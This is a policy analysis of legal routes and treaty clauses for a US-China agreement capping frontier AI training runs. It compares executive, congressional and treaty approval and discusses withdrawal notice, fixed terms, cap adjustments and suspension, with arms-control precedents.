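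These inputs probably make the congressional and treaty routes look better than they are. The hazard estimates for past agreements may reflect which agreements became treaties rather than any effect of the route. If every form faced the same 50 per cent risk of reversal, the congressional route would fall to 18 months and the treaty to 7.5. Seeking congressional approval after the president acts alone would then add nothing to the 42 months.

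Months in force matter little, however, if companies can ignore the cap. If we count only the months in which American law binds companies, acting alone scores zero. The congressional route still scores 21.6 months, assuming that the same statute sets the cap, and the treaty scores at most 10.2. Acting alone and then asking Congress also scores 21.6, because the law would take effect in month 6 if it took effect at all. The early agreement adds 24 months of voluntary compliance to that.

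The value of those voluntary months depends on the companies. If each counts as half a month of binding law, acting alone scores 21, just below the congressional route, while the staged approach scores 33.6. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation. A voluntary training cap might hold for a while, but a company close to an important result would have a strong reason to break it.

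### Acting first and asking Congress later

The staged approach comes out ahead partly because the calculation leaves out any resentment that acting first might cause. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating with Iran, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal Congress had not approved. Senators who learned of a finished AI agreement from the news might vote against it for that reason alone.

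If resentment cut the chance of approval from 50 to 40 per cent, the staged approach would produce 17.3 months of binding law instead of 21.6, along with 27.6 voluntary months. It would still beat going straight to Congress if a voluntary month were worth more than about a sixth of a month of law. A failed vote could also hurt the existing agreement by giving the next president an excuse to leave. If rejection by Congress raised the risk of reversal from 50 to more than 70 per cent, the president would have done better not to seek approval.

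Involving senators early would reduce this danger. In 1985 the Senate created a bipartisan group of senators to observe the arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Three years later the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with only five votes against. A similar group could observe the AI dialogue now, at almost no cost.

Fading urgency may be harder to deal with. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent legal work after technology executives warned of the dangers of AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, a president could use the crisis to sign a voluntary cap, but Congress might lose interest before it voted.

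A partial agreement that is easy to approve can reduce pressure for a complete one, as happened after the nuclear test talks of 1963. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts how negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban and settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. The Senate approved it within two months. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the public's main concern, and pressure for a complete ban eased. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. For AI, a hotline and a voluntary cap could calm the public in the same way while leaving inspections for later.

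To keep pressure on Congress, the president's agreement could be set to expire in month 12 unless Congress had approved it. If the chance of approval stayed at 50 per cent, this deadline would cut the expected time in force from 45.6 months to 30.6. It would have to raise that chance to about 90 per cent to make up the loss. But if only binding law counts, any increase in the chance of approval is a gain. A president who expects companies to ignore a voluntary cap should therefore accept the deadline, while one who trusts them to comply should not.

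The most detailed public plan for reaching an agreement in stages comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They describe the stages as one possible pathway and not a recommendation. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Officials would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on the most consequential systems, and notify each other of very large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps.

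The incident channel announced in September resembles the second of these stages. An American president could do nearly everything up to that point alone. The exception is giving reliable notice of private training runs, which would require a law making companies report their plans, so Congress would have to act earlier than the plan's order suggests.

### Splitting the terms between instruments

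The parties can also divide an agreement by subject and use a different route for each part. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev did this with two arms control agreements they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. It went to the Senate, which approved it by 88 to 2. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years and went to both houses of Congress. Both agreements took effect on 3 October, 130 days after signature.

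Negotiators could split an AI agreement according to what the US president can lawfully promise. A sole executive agreement could set up the incident channel and cover incidents the government already knows about. A congressional-executive agreement could contain the cap on companies, their duty to report incidents, and inspections of their data centres. Military training runs could go into a separate instrument, which the United States would have to approve by treaty or statute. Separating them would let the EU join the civilian part without waiting for 27 national ratifications.

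Splitting the agreement into civilian and military parts lets the easier civilian terms start at once, and they would survive if the military part were rejected. But it also makes the military terms easier to abandon. China might open its data centres to inspectors under the civilian agreement, and the Senate might then reject limits on the Pentagon. To guard against this, the civilian agreement could let either side suspend inspections if the military agreement was not in force by a set date. It would also have to specify which agreement covers a company training a model under a defence contract. Otherwise, both governments could move their largest training runs into such contracts, where neither agreement would clearly apply.

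Others would agree on the terms in stages, starting with a loose framework. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* proposed a structure "more flexible than a classic treaty". The ozone agreements worked in a similar way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries mainly to research and cooperation, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added cuts in the production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

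AI may not allow two years of research before the first limits, as in the ozone model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes this objection and proposes setting the cap in the first stage and deciding later when to relax it. That seems the better design for a fast-moving technology, because a delay in the second stage would leave the cap in place, whereas under the ozone model it would leave no limits in place.

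### What the published drafts would have states sign

Most proposals since 2023 use a threshold based on computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. It proposes requiring audits of the model and the company when a run exceeds the threshold, rather than banning such runs. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In the United States, the power to pause development would need a statute.

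The MIRI draft of November 2025 is much stricter. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

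The draft has fifteen articles, but none covers ratification or the conditions for entry into force. Negotiators would have to decide whether it could take effect with only the United States and China. Each party would then have 120 days to find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. Parties would also have to pass any laws needed to punish prohibited research. No American president could meet those terms alone, and 120 days would be far too short if Congress had not already acted. The United States was in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for much longer than that, over a less demanding set of inspections.

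The agreement would be easy to amend. The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, and an amendment would take effect for every party as soon as the Council's members agreed. American senators would probably object that a president could rewrite the agreement without them, and other countries would probably object that they had no vote. Under an earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the council would have fifteen members and an amendment to the main text would need every party's acceptance. That arrangement would be fairer, but any one country could block a necessary change.

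MIRI published that earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to one second-hand account, political advisers told MIRI that "agreement" would attract support more easily but sounded easier to back out of. MIRI chose "treaty" because it wanted to describe what it believed survival required, rather than the nearest politically acceptable step. The longer draft of November 2025 uses "agreement" instead. That word is probably safer in Washington, because opponents could cite the label "treaty" to argue that the document needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

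### Clauses that lengthen a commitment

#### Withdrawal notice

A long notice period extends an agreement's expected life whichever route the president uses. If the new president in the calculation had to give 12 months' notice, the expected life of a sole executive agreement would rise from 42 to 48 months, and that of an agreement made through the staged approach would rise to 50.4 months. The six-month gain for the sole executive agreement is larger than the 3.6 months gained by asking Congress for approval, and it requires only a sentence in the text.

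Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice of withdrawal, while Finke recommends four. The proposals differ because they are meant to protect different countries. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that could leave in four months would have time to respond. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

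The MIRI draft does more to protect the countries that stay. A party could leave only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from nuclear treaties. In the 12 months before it left, it would have to place its large chip clusters under approved control or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

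These exit terms would probably deter some governments from joining and might not bind one determined to leave. A country that believed its supreme interests were at stake would be more likely to stay in the agreement and cheat, or to leave without observing the terms, than to give up its chips first. For an agreement between only the United States and China, requiring 12 months' notice without surrendering chips looks more realistic. It would give the other side time to prepare, though companies in both countries would use the same year to get ready for a race.

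The clause should also require a full new notice period if a country cancels its notice and later decides to withdraw again. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve.

#### Fixed terms

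An agreement with no end date continues unless a president withdraws from it, while a fixed-term agreement lapses unless a president renews it. A two-year agreement signed in January 2027 would be badly timed, because it would expire in the month a new president took office.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that could be extended by two years. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement or let it end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed, including START and the Paris Agreement, specified conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end.

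A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Finke also warns that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its final years preparing for a surge. If they stockpiled chips, the first months after expiry might be more dangerous than the period before the agreement.

An extension clause can at least make renewal quick. New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The Senate had approved this clause with the rest of the treaty, so President Biden could extend New START in February 2021, two weeks after taking office, without another vote. If an AI agreement had the same clause and expired a few months after an inauguration, a supportive president would have time to renew it.

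#### Reviews and adjustments

A fixed cap on computation would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay under the cap and build a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the cap was set. Their draft agreement schedules a review conference only every three years, but the head of its technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

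Scholefield and colleagues describe other proposals for reviewing thresholds, one at least yearly and another as often as every couple of months. Such frequent reviews would be unworkable if each change needed new domestic approval. The Montreal Protocol handles this by letting its parties tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which they adopt by a vote that binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment on refrigerant gases.

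For AI, lowering the cap could be an adjustment, while extending the agreement to research would be an amendment. The American statute would have to direct a regulator to adopt each new cap. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat one set of later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as enforceable law, and a company could make the same argument about a revised cap.

#### Reciprocal suspension

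A party that discovers cheating needs an option between tolerating the breach and ending the whole agreement. International law already allows a party to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but governments can argue for months about what counts as serious. A clause in the agreement can set out the steps for responding to a breach in advance.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sharing data on its forces. The United States withheld its own data in stages over the following months. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, and the treaty remained formally in force until it expired in February 2026. Suspension therefore ended most of the verification but preserved the central commitment to limit warheads.

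An AI agreement could copy that order deliberately. If China turned away an inspection team, the United States could immediately refuse Chinese inspectors and stop sending incident reports. The cap would stay in force for perhaps another 60 days while the two sides tried to settle the dispute. The cap should end last because a training run completed during the dispute could not be undone, whereas inspections could resume. Sixty days of uninspected computing would still be a risk, and American officials might accept it only if satellites and intelligence agencies could still observe the largest data centres.

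### Objections to signing anything

Some analysts support talks with China but oppose an agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, welcomed discussion of shared risks and crisis channels but urged American officials to avoid binding commitments "at all costs". It also objected to Treasury officials leading the American side, arguing that they might agree to technical standards because they wanted something to announce at a summit.

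R Street's main argument is that a formal limit hurts the side that obeys it. A country can leave openly and build while its former partners are still organised around the old limits, as Japan did after giving notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. It can also stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

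The naval example supports a weaker conclusion than R Street draws. Japan's notice took effect only at the end of 1936, and it ended the treaty for every party. By then, the United States, Britain and France had signed new limits among themselves, with a clause that let them build larger ships if an outsider did. They used that clause in 1938. The biological weapons example is stronger, but that convention had no inspectors. The example is therefore a good argument against an AI agreement without inspections, which a hurried summit might produce.

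The real disagreement is over whether inspections could work. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage and that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules. This is persuasive about research, which a few people can do with ordinary equipment, and it is a serious problem for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft. It is less persuasive about very large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Intelligence agencies can therefore find the buildings, and an agreement could require operators to hand over records of chip use. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. However, computation is a poorer measure than tonnage because the same amount of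 it produces more capable models as training methods improve.

Governments also differ over what they would gain by cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If both governments believed that, they would have good reason to keep even a weak agreement, and the approval route would matter much less. But if either believed that a secret lead would be decisive, domestic approval, such as a vote in Congress, would not reassure the other, and the agreement would depend on detecting violations.

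Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation, objects that frontier development involves dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, using published knowledge and chips that anyone can buy. No country can control that alone. An agreement between the two leading countries would help, but perhaps not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that without wider enforcement the next country would catch up with them in a couple of years. If so, the later months in the 60-month calculation would be worth little unless others had joined. That is a reason to make accession easy for the EU and to start the EU's approval procedure early.

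A fast agreement might also lock in bad terms. Negotiators working towards a summit might set the cap too high to matter, leave out military runs or accept a weak inspection clause. They might get the balance between the two countries wrong. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. American senators have the opposite concern. When Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement, it added a demand from Senator Henry Jackson that no future treaty leave the United States with inferior forces. An equal cap would reduce the American lead over time, and Congress might reject it for that reason.

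This risk is greater when a president acts alone, because the terms are fixed before Congress holds a hearing. Clauses that make an agreement last also preserve its mistakes, so the notice period need not be the same for every term. An incident channel does little harm even if it is badly designed, so it could reasonably have no end date and a long notice period. If a cap on computation is based on a guess about what level is dangerous, its first version could instead last two or three years, expire well away from an inauguration, and include a power to lower the cap sooner.
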